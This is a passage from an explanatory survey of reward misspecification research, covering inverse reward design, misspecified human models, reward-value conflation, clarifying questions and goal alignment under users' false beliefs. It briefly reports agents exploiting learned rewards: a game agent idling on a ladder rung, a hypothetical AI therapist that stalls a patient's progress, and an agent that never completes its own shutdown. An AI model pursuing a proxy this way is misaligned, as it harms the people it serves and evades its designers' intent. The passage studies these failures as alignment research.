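Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero point of each candidate reward function is set. Suppose one candidate scores two routes at 10 and 8, and another scores them at 1 and 4. The second route has the better worst case, 4 against 1. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's scores doesn't change their order, but it gives the first route the better worst case, 10 against 8. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the best was to score the average behaviour from training as zero under every candidate.

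In a realistic environment, the robot can't compute Z exactly, because it would have to plan a route for every reward function that Alice could have written. One approximation uses a random sample of these functions. In another, the robot infers Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the proxy's training route β times.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots that used inverse reward design with robots that took the proxy reward literally, on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked about as well when the proxy was a linear function of these measurements. It did much worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that was trained on the familiar terrains and sometimes mistook lava for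 the target. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't show whether people choose reward functions as the model assumes.

The agent needs a lot of background knowledge to make this inference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says it must know the proxy, the alternatives the designer could have written, and the behaviour each would produce in training. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that the method can't handle a designer whose model of the agent is wrong.

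A mistake about the training environment can be just as harmful. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Alice also tested her proxy on the map with the lava. If lava were worth −10, she would have had only a 2% chance of writing a proxy that sent the robot through it. The robot therefore becomes 98% sure that lava is harmless. If it then draws ten reward functions from its posterior, there is an 84% chance that none of them gives lava −10, in which case worst-case planning sends the robot through the lava.

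### With no stated reward at all

Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching what the person does. Dragan (2023), in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, describes a setting where the reward function exists only in the person's head and the agent has to optimise it without ever observing it.

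The robot has a reason to learn more about θ because its own reward depends on it. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate this with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie aware that it was unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant food too.

The lava example shows when a question is worthwhile. A robot that maximizes average reward takes the short route, for an expected reward of −7.5. If it first asks Alice about lava and she answers correctly, it will take the short route for −3 half the time and the detour for −8 the other half. The average is then −5.5, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 2.

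Both approaches work only if the robot has a correct model of how the person's choices depend on what they want. The choice is a proxy in inverse reward design, and an action or an answer in the cooperative game. Dragan points out that researchers usually assume noisy rationality, and calls the assumption "completely wrong", though sometimes useful. Real people are short-sighted, overestimate their control over events, struggle with unfamiliar controls and sometimes misperceive the behaviour they are judging.

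### When the model of the person is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which wrong assumptions about how people behave the method can tolerate. People with the true reward R* behave according to some rule g, but the learner assumes a different rule f, so it infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). The mistake is harmless if R̂ always ranks policies in the same order as R*.

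A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any mistake. Noisy rationality tolerates a wrong value of β, because that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. If R̂ only needs to have the same optimal policies as R*, noisy rationality also works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later.

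Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and about 0.5 means that the rankings are almost unrelated. They found that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function isn't guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

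Suppose someone can go straight to a destination or stop at a shop on the way, and two reward functions differ only in that the second adds 890 for entering the shop and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. A person with a discount factor of 0.89 behaves the same way under both, because the changes cancel (890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0). With a discount factor of 0.90, the second function makes stopping at the shop worse by 10. A learner that assumes 0.90 can't tell from this person's behaviour which reward function is right, even though the two may favour different routes at 0.90.

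A false belief about how the world works has the same effect. In Skalse and Abate's example, the floor of a grid is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it.

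These are worst cases, and the shop example needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might avoid the problem by excluding such reward functions in advance, if the true reward were known not to be among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They also prove a more optimistic result.

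In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines which end they prefer. The learner sees a single choice, 0.9, and infers from the noisy rationality model that θ is close to 1. Suppose people follow this model exactly, except that anyone with θ below 0.001 is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, even these people pick from it less than 0.1% of the time, and the KL divergence between their behaviour and the model is below 0.02. But a θ close to 0 is now the most likely explanation of the observed choice.

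Hong and colleagues consider such a precisely placed error unlikely. Their optimistic result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, once an increase in a parameter has started to make an action less likely, further increases can't make it more likely again. The error in the inferred parameters θ̂ then satisfies

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D

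where D is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, and c measures how strong the concavity is. A better model of the person therefore gives a better guarantee about the reward.

They also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the upper bound on D is 8 for an error of only 0.01 in the person's beliefs about transition probabilities. For comparison, always pressing the left switch has a divergence of 0.69 from a coin flip.

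In experiments, the reward error stayed small when the model error was small. For one test, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, and the inferred reward steadily improved as they mixed more of this policy into the learner's model of the person.

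Skalse and Abate criticise this work for measuring the distance between reward functions by their parameters, since two reward functions can have almost the same parameters and rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to its assumption that a single reward function fits the data best. But the two sets of results are compatible. In Lunar Lander the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so few different rewards could explain the same behaviour. If a learner can assign any reward to any transition, different rewards can always explain the same behaviour. A large neural network trained as a reward model is probably closer to the second case.

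In the talk, Dragan is cautiously hopeful that the theory's concavity assumption, though probably not quite true of people, is close enough for better models of people to lead to better reward models. Dragan reports making little progress on such models after years of trying, and suggests using what large AI models have learned about human behaviour. Even a rough model may be very useful. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality made inference much worse, but that identifying the right type of irrationality often helped a great deal even when its assumed strength was wrong.

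### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose things for what they lead to, and a learner can mistake this for wanting the things themselves. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumes she enjoys vegetables would cook more of them.

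The paper's definition uses the reward r(s) of a state and its value V*(s). The value is the total future reward, in excess of the long-run average, that an agent can expect if it starts in s and behaves optimally. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

c · r̂ + k = (1 − α) · r + α · V*

for some positive number c, some number k and some α above 0 and up to 1. The number α is the degree of conflation. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policies it favours. (The paper writes β for α.)

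Its main example has an ordinary state with reward 0, an intermediate goal with reward −1 and a real goal with reward M. In the ordinary state, the action "move" takes the agent to the intermediate goal with probability ε and otherwise has no effect. From the intermediate goal, "move" leads to the real goal, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state. The agent can also stay in the ordinary state or at the intermediate goal.

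Let ε be 0.01 and M be 103. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 102, or 1 per step, which is the best possible rate. The table shows what happens when the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value, with values measured relative to the ordinary state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with 5% conflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate goal | −1 | 100 | 4.05 |
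| Real goal | 103 | 102 | 102.95 |

An agent that maximises this proxy stays at the intermediate goal and collects 4.05 per step, because going round would earn only 1.05. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment. A conflation of just over 2% is enough to cause this. The paper proves that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

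The failure depends on the long wait in the ordinary state. The agent described earlier, which mistakenly earned M/20 per step at the intermediate goal, would still pursue the real goal if that wait averaged 15 steps instead of 100.

Standard reward learning can produce conflation without anyone intending it. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they judge each clip by its total reward. The paper assumes that people also consider how promising the situation is at the end of the clip, so they add the value of the final state. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the starting state's reward cancels out. The person's choice then depends only on the difference in value between the final states, which the learner attributes to reward. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant,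 which is complete conflation. In the example, the learner would assign the three states rewards of 0, 100 and 102. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the learner ends up with a mixture of reward and value.

A learner can try to separate reward from value by fitting a function for each at the same time. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a choice model of this kind in 2024. It still assumes the learner knows how people combine reward and value when they choose.

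Rewarding progress can be harmless. If the agent gains reward on entering a useful state and loses it on leaving, with the right adjustment for discounting, the ranking of policies doesn't change. The shop example worked this way for the person whose discount factor matched. A conflated proxy instead keeps rewarding the agent for as long as it stays in the state.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from video games. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards, and their agent for *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* adds a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer ones,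 especially since a cured patient would stop coming. Similarly, an agent rewarded for steps towards its own shutdown might keep taking them and never shut down. The paper concedes that its exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases like these.

In the three-state example, the learner has a false belief about how the person chooses. The person wants something simple and has correct beliefs about how to get it, so neither of the two main accounts of misspecification describes this failure well.

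### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A learner that doubts its model of the person can ask for better evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that does this. Someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by repeatedly guiding it through the movement. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

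Merker and colleagues modify noisy-rational choice so that the person can pay more attention to some features than to others. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so a feature that the person cares about but ignored looks the same as one that doesn't matter.

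The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, judging the variation against simulated demonstrators who either did or didn't try to control each feature. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it assumes the person attended mostly to that feature in the new demonstrations and mostly to the other features in the original ones.

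In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and could ask for up to five more. It generally learned the true reward faster than robots that asked about random features, though the gain depended on which features were neglected. The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so this test couldn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

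Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot had named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers took the movements that the robot's learned reward ranked highest and scored their true reward from 0 for the worst possible movement to 1 for the best. New demonstrations raised this score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. The people did not find the task significantly less demanding when the robot named the feature, and only five of them preferred that condition. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself.

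The improvement depended on how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When it weighted all features equally, demonstrations from people who had heard the explanation reduced the reward by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the robot had grounds for using that weighting only in the explanation condition, where people had been told what to attend to.

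## Goals given under false beliefs about the agent

Merker and colleagues' robot asks about things its user was too busy to consider, but people also give bad instructions because they are wrong about what an agent can do. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) gave the first formal model of bad instructions that come from such false beliefs. They argue that people's inability to model the robot correctly is central to the value alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue what its users really want.

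### Explaining plans by correcting beliefs

Their model grew out of research on how robots can explain their plans. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block to another place. Fetch may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and crouching, so it plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm (which also makes it crouch), move, and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know that Fetch may topple expects only the other three steps and sees no reason for it to tuck in its arm.

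The Fetch robot's model differs from the person's in three ways: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm produces the crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues have the robot search for the smallest correction that makes its plan optimal in the person's model, a process they call model reconciliation. Here, the robot only needs to say that moving requires a tucked arm.

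Model reconciliation became part of a wider framework called human-aware AI, in which a system keeps a model of what its user believes about it. *Human-Aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) lists three asymmetries that lead users to expect the wrong behaviour: users and AI systems may know different things, differ in their ability to reason, or use different vocabularies.

*Goal Alignment* turns model reconciliation around. The robot doesn't correct the user's false beliefs, but uses them to work out what the user wanted.

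### Goals instead of rewards

Mechergui and Sreedharan have the user state a goal instead of a reward function, because people are bad at writing reward functions. They cite psychological evidence that people naturally plan in terms of goals and subgoals. They also assume that every action has a certain result, so a single sequence of actions is enough to reach a goal. If instructions still go wrong in such a simple setting, the difficulty of writing reward functions can't be the reason.

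This rules out only half of the complexity account. A goal can have any number of conditions, so what people want may still be too complex to state.

Researchers call this setting classical planning. A state consists of facts, known as fluents, that are either true or false, so n fluents give 2ⁿ possible states. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it. It also has add effects, which become true, and delete effects, which become false. If s is the set of fluents that are true now, then after action a the set is

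(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A goal is a set of fluents that must be true at the end, whatever else is true. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal from the starting state, and its cost is the number of actions.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user wants tea made with good leaves but doesn't say so, and the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user also suggests that the robot put a ladder by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

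We can fill in the details as follows. The table shows what the user believes about the robot's actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place ladder | none | ladder in place | none |
| Climb ladder | ladder in place | ladder climbed | none |
| Take good leaves | ladder climbed | holding good leaves | none |
| Take poor leaves | none | holding poor leaves | none |
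| Brew good leaves | holding good leaves | tea made, good leaves used | holding good leaves |
| Brew poor leaves | holding poor leaves | tea made | holding poor leaves |

In reality, climbing the ladder is impossible, but the robot has a long arm and can take the good leaves without it. There are six fluents, all false at the start, and so 64 possible states. In the user's model of the robot, the suggested plan makes four fluents true: tea made, good leaves used, ladder in place and ladder climbed.

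### Misaligned goals

Let Gᴴ be the goal the user states and G* the hidden goal, which contains everything the user wants. A stated goal is misaligned if the robot has a plan π such that

T(π) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π) ⊉ G*

where T(π) is the state that π really leads to. In other words, the robot can do what the user said without doing everything the user wanted. "Make tea" is misaligned because the robot can brew the poor leaves.

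Like the definition of a hackable pair, this definition doesn't require the agent to choose the bad plan. If the good leaves were the nearest, a robot that follows the shortest plan would satisfy the user, but "make tea" would still be misaligned because the robot could use the poor leaves. Oddly, the goal would count as aligned if the robot couldn't make tea at all, because no plan would achieve it.

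Some omissions are harmless. A person who asks a robot for tea doesn't need to mention water if every plan the robot has for making tea uses it.

The robot must find a plan that achieves the hidden goal, if such a plan exists, while asking as few questions as possible. Mechergui and Sreedharan call this human-aware goal alignment. The robot knows its own model, the user's model of it, the stated goal and the user's plan. It can ask whether a given fluent is part of the hidden goal, and the user always answers correctly.

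Users can answer a specific question from the robot, such as whether they would mind tea made without water. Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't work, because users can't list conditions that they take for granted.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also assume that the hidden goal includes the stated goal, and that the user's plan would achieve the whole hidden goal if the user's beliefs were true. In the example, the hidden goal must therefore include "tea made" and may include any combination of the other three fluents the user expects, which leaves eight possibilities. If the user also wants to avoid a side effect, the model's designer can add a fluent for its absence, such as "floor not wet".

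### A hardness result about planning

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Deciding whether a plan exists is one of the hardest problems of that kind, so it is enough to show that any planning problem can be expressed as a goal alignment problem.

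In the reduction, the robot has the actions and starting state of the original planning problem, and the original goal is the hidden goal. The user wrongly believes that the robot also has an action with no preconditions that achieves the whole goal at once, and the user's plan consists of that one action. The robot may ask about every fluent. It can then satisfy the user if and only if the original planning problem has a solution.

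Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a hard computational problem remains even without the usual complications of value alignment. But in this proof, the problem is hard only because planning is hard. The robot can learn the entire hidden goal by asking, but it then has to work out whether it can achieve that goal. It would face the same difficulty if the user had correct beliefs and stated the goal in full.

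### Choosing the questions

The algorithm first checks that the robot can achieve the stated goal. The robot then simulates the user's plan in the user's model and tries to achieve every fluent that is true at the end. If it can, it doesn't need to ask anything, because the hidden goal can't contain any other fluents. In the tea example, the robot can't achieve them all, because one of them is "ladder climbed".

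The robot therefore has to ask questions. The length of the user's plan is a clue to what else the user wants. In the user's own model, making tea takes two steps, so someone who describes four steps probably wants more than tea. For each fluent f, the robot finds the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both f and the stated goal. The probability that f is part of the hidden goal is proportional to

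exp(−β · |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|)

where C(πᴴ) is the cost of the user's plan and C(π_f) is the cost of that shortest plan. This is noisy-rational choice applied to plans. With β = 1, "good leaves used" and "ladder climbed" both get a weight of 1, because achieving either along with the tea takes four steps. "Ladder in place" takes three steps and gets a weight of 0.37.

The robot prefers questions whose answers would tell it whether it can satisfy the user, rather than just asking about the most likely fluent. Asking about "ladder climbed" would tell it this, because that is the only fluent it can't achieve. If the user says yes, no plan will work, and if the user says no, the robot can achieve everything else. An answer about the leaves, by contrast, wouldn't tell the robot whether it can satisfy the user.

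The robot stops asking when it can't achieve everything the user has confirmed, or when it can achieve everything the user hasn't ruled out. The user doesn't care whether the robot climbs the ladder, so the robot takes the good leaves, makes the tea and puts the ladder by the cupboard. Placing the ladder is pointless, but the robot never asked about it. If the user had said yes to climbing the ladder, the robot would have given up, even though it could have made good tea.

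In the worst case, the robot asks about every fluent, so it always finds a plan if one exists. Mechergui and Sreedharan tried the algorithm on their own encoding of the tea example. Over ten runs, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions and at most eight. A single question would have been enough, because climbing the ladder was again the only thing the robot couldn't do. The ranking evidently doesn't always put the most useful question first.

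The original algorithm assumed that if the robot can achieve each of several fluents, it can also achieve them together. In the revised version of *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) dropped this assumption, though their estimate of a question's value still treats the probabilities of different fluents as independent.

Both versions require the robot to know exactly what the user believes about it. If the robot doesn't know that the user expects good leaves at the top of the ladder, its simulation won't include them and it will never ask about them. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) consider this requirement unrealistic for robots that help disabled people, because users would have to describe everything they believe. Their wheelchair-mounted robot arm instead uses a language model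 to guess what the user has wrong. For example, when someone asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, it works out that they mean a green mug it hasn't detected.

### Tests with simulated users

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five problems from each of five standard planning domains. In Blocksworld, for instance, the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Driverlog it uses trucks and drivers to deliver packages. They compared how many questions the algorithm asked with how many a simple method would ask if it checked every fluent the user expects beyond the stated goal. The table gives averages per problem.

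| Domain | Questions, simple method | Questions, algorithm | Problems with no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0 of 5 |
| Driverlog | 23.4 | 2.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Elevators | 24.6 | 4.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Logistics | 12.4 | 6.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Rover | 53.4 | 5.9 | 4 of 5 |

The algorithm asked slightly fewer questions than the simple method in Blocksworld and far fewer in the other domains. Most of the reduction came from the 13 problems in which the robot could achieve everything the user expected, and so had nothing to ask. In the other 12, the algorithm asked 63% as many questions as the simple method. Mechergui and Sreedharan didn't test asking in random order with the same stopping rules, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

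Mechergui and Sreedharan simulated all the users in these tests by removing random preconditions and delete effects from the description of each domain. The simulated users therefore always overestimated the robot, because they believed that its actions had fewer requirements and fewer side effects than they actually had. To get the stated goal, the researchers removed one random condition from the true goal. They did this separately from the changes to the domain description, so the users' false beliefs were unrelated to what was missing from the stated goal.

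*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses the same definition of misalignment to test small open-weight language models. In one example, a user tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

In the experiments, the language model saw the user's plan, the incomplete goal, the true starting state, and the one the user believed in, and had to name the complete goal. None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 named the goal exactly in 13% of Blocksworld problems without asking questions, and in 42% when it could ask. But in the Rovers domain, asking questions reduced the success rate of Qwen 3.5, a model of similar size, from 52% to 37%. After asking, the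 models more often added conditions that the user didn't want.

Another language model played the user. It often listed the whole goal in its answers, which made the task too easy, and it sometimes gave false information. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers chose the missing conditions at random.

### Where the false beliefs come in

The definition of a misaligned goal depends on what the user said, what the user wanted and what the robot can do, but not on what the user believes. The hidden goal has the same role as the true reward in other models, so the definition again compares a stated objective with a true one. The user's beliefs matter only for explaining why they stated the wrong goal and for inferring the right one.

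Under this definition, false beliefs about the robot are neither necessary nor sufficient for misalignment. If a person wrongly thinks that the robot will climb a ladder but asks for tea made with good leaves, the goal is still aligned. The goal is misaligned if they forget to mention the leaves, even if they know exactly what the robot can do.

Even in the tea example, the false belief about the ladder doesn't cause the failure, because the quickest way to make tea would still be to use the poor leaves if the robot could climb. Mechergui and Sreedharan themselves suggest that the user may have forgotten to specify the quality, or overlooked the possibility of using poor leaves. Forgetting isn't a false belief about the robot. Overlooking a plan is closer to the belief-gap account, but it is a failure of reasoning, and the formal model represents only differences in knowledge. The model also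 assumes that the user and the robot share a vocabulary.

*BASIS* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice users' mistaken beliefs, includes a case in which a user misreads an error message about a missing software module and bases a request on that misreading. The agent actually needs to switch to the correct software environment. If the user had understood the error, they would have asked for something else.

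Mechergui and Sreedharan's claim that false beliefs are a foundational cause of misspecification is a hypothesis about people, and neither their definition nor their experiments test it. Their results support two weaker claims. Users can misstate what they want even when they don't have to write a reward function, and a robot that knows what the user expected a plan to achieve can learn from the plan even if it can't carry it out. *Expectation Alignment* returns to reward functions and replaces the hidden goal with expectation sets, which are conditions on how often the agent should visit particular states.

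### Wishes that seem unavoidable

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) models people who don't ask for some of the things they want because they falsely believe those things will happen anyway. For example, a tourist asks an AI agent for a plan to get to an art museum. The tourist would also like to see the river and the city centre, but doesn't say so because they don't know that the city has a metro and assume that every route passes both. The agent sends them by metro, and they see neither.

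The agent's model and the user's model are MDPs with the same states, actions and goal but different transition functions. A bottleneck is a state that every possible path from the start to the goal passes through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model that the user wants the agent to visit. A policy is guaranteed to achieve the implicit subgoals if every path it could take to the goal passes through all of them.

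If the user's model is correct, an agent can't reach the goal without visiting the bottlenecks in that model. Only a false belief can therefore cause this kind of failure, and correcting it would help. A tourist who knew about the metro, for example, would have a reason to mention the city centre. But this result depends on an assumption, because Tulli and colleagues model only wishes that the user thinks the agent can't avoid fulfilling. Their model doesn't cover a tourist who knew about the metro and forgot to mention the city centre.

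Unlike the tea-making robot, the agent doesn't need to know exactly what the user believes. It starts with a possibly infinite set of models that the user might have. Bottlenecks depend on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so the agent has to check only a finite number of cases. To test a state, it calculates the best value it could get if reaching the goal earned a reward and visiting that state incurred a larger penalty. If the value is positive, the agent can reach the goal without visiting the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck.

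A very broad set of models isn't much use, however. If the user might believe any transition function is the true one, any state could be a bottleneck in the user's model, and the agent would have to treat every state as a possible subgoal.

The agent collects the bottlenecks from all the models and works out which combinations of them it can visit on the way to the goal. It then plans its questions by solving another MDP, in which each question carries a penalty. As in goal alignment, it stops when it can visit all the bottlenecks the user hasn't ruled out, or when it can't visit all the ones the user has confirmed. Tulli and colleagues prove that the agent minimises the expected number of questions by asking first about bottlenecks that it can't visit at all.

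Suppose the tourist's expected route includes a bridge, the city centre and the harbour. The bridge is closed, and the agent can pass through the centre or the harbour but not both. If the tourist is equally likely to care or not care about each place, asking about the bridge first takes 1.75 questions on average, because half the time the tourist wants to cross it and the agent knows after one question that no route is acceptable. Asking about the city centre first takes at least 2.25 questions on average.

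The 2025 paper assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers, and the theorem can fail without this assumption. If there is a 99% chance that the tourist cares about the centre, a 99% chance for the harbour and a 1% chance for the bridge, starting with the bridge takes 2.97 questions on average. Asking about the centre and then the harbour takes 2.01, because the tourist probably wants both and the agent can then stop asking.

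In tests on small grid worlds, the method often needed far fewer questions than asking about every bottleneck. On 8-by-8 grids, it needed an average of 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four types of world. In the fourth, which consists of four connected rooms, it saved no questions. It also took more than five minutes to compute on these grids, which have only 64 states.

In the version published in 2026, Tulli and colleagues added a study with 54 people. Each person compared a robot that asked about every possible location or action with one that asked a single question chosen by the algorithm. In one scenario, they wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, and believed the trip required a ferry. In the other, they wanted coffee made from the dark roast beans on the shelf, and believed the robot couldn't get the light roast from the fridge or pantry. Here the user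 underestimates the robot, a case that Mechergui and Sreedharan's simulations didn't include.

Overall, 37 of the 54 participants said they would rather buy the robot that asked one question. The preference was clearer in the museum scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions, than in the coffee scenario, where it asked five. The method assumes that users always answer correctly, but participants chose the answers that matched the best way of doing the task only 68% of the time. The scenarios also supplied the false beliefs and the unstated wishes, so the study doesn't show how often people leave something out because it seems unavoidable.

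## Rewards written to produce expected behaviour

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan treat a reward function as a person's attempt to produce behaviour they already have in mind, and call the function misspecified when it does not produce that behaviour. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024) is an earlier version of the paper with the same framework.

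### What the person expects and what the agent does

The framework describes the task twice. Each description, called a domain, is an MDP without its reward function:

Dᴿ = ⟨S, Aᴿ, Tᴿ, γᴿ, s₀⟩

Dᴴ = ⟨S, Aᴴ, Tᴴ, γᴴ, s₀⟩

The agent model, Dᴿ, contains the agent's actual actions and their effects. The human model, Dᴴ, contains what the person believes about the agent. The two models share the states S and start state s₀ but can differ in everything else. In the two-switch example, the left switch leads to the safe state in Dᴿ, but the right switch leads there in Dᴴ because the person has confused the switches.

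The person's expectations form a set Eᴴ. Each expectation e = ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩ consists of some states Sₑ, a comparison O (<, >, ≤, ≥ or =) and a number k from 0 to 1. A policy satisfies e in a given domain if

Σ x(s) O k

where x(s) is the policy's occupancy frequency in that domain and the sum runs over the states in Sₑ. In words, the agent should spend more than, less than or exactly a certain share of its time in those states. The person at the switches has two expectations. ⟨{safe}, >, 0⟩ means that the agent should reach the safe state, and ⟨{unsafe}, =, 0⟩ means that it should never enter the unsafe one.

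Mechergui and Sreedharan chose occupancy frequencies because these extend the idea of a goal to states along the way and to the probability of reaching a state. They don't claim that people think in numerical limits. The framework can also represent a preference for visiting places in a certain order, if each state records where the agent has already been.

People could in principle give the system Eᴴ itself, but a reward function is often much shorter, since a few lines of code can cover millions of states.

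The last component is the planning function Pᴴ, which takes a domain and a reward function R and returns the policies that the person thinks the agent might choose. The table gives the three main definitions of Pᴴ and applies them to a reward of 10 for pressing the right switch.

| Term | Condition | At the switches |
|---|---|---|
| Human-sufficient reward | Every policy in Pᴴ(⟨Dᴴ, R⟩) satisfies every e in Eᴴ, judged in Dᴴ | Yes. The person predicts "always right" and believes it leads to the safe state |
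| Misspecified reward | R is human-sufficient, but some policy that is optimal for ⟨Dᴿ, R⟩ fails some e in Eᴴ, judged in Dᴿ | Yes. The agent presses right and enters the unsafe state |
| Expectation-aligned policy | The policy satisfies every e in Eᴴ, judged in Dᴿ | "Always left" |

A reward function is human-sufficient if it would work as far as the person can tell. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if it might not work in reality. The agent must find an expectation-aligned policy, whether or not the stated reward favours it, or recognise that none exists.

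These conditions are pass or fail. An agent fails whether it spends 0.1% or 90% of its time in the unsafe state, so the framework has no counterpart to regret.

### Where the person can go wrong

Mechergui and Sreedharan separate three kinds of error, which we can illustrate with the switches:

- The person may have false beliefs about the task, such as which switch leads where.
- The person may know the wiring but predict the wrong policy. Suppose they give 1 for every step in the safe state, and a single bonus of 10 for pressing the right switch because it uses less electricity. They assume that an endless stream of rewards must beat a single 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 the stream is worth only 9, so the agent presses right.
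- The person may predict the policy correctly but misjudge what it does. If the left switch fails once in a thousand presses and sends the agent to the unsafe state, someone who ignores small probabilities will think that "always left" never goes there.

The formulas cover only the first two. Human-sufficiency depends on whether the predicted policies satisfy the expectations in Dᴴ, not on whether the person thinks they do. If the person knows about the faulty switch but overlooks the consequence, the reward they write isn't human-sufficient. The definition of misspecification applies only to human-sufficient rewards, so this one doesn't count as misspecified, even though the outcome is the same. The definition also excludes bugs in the reward function's code, which Mechergui and Sreedharan list as a limitation.

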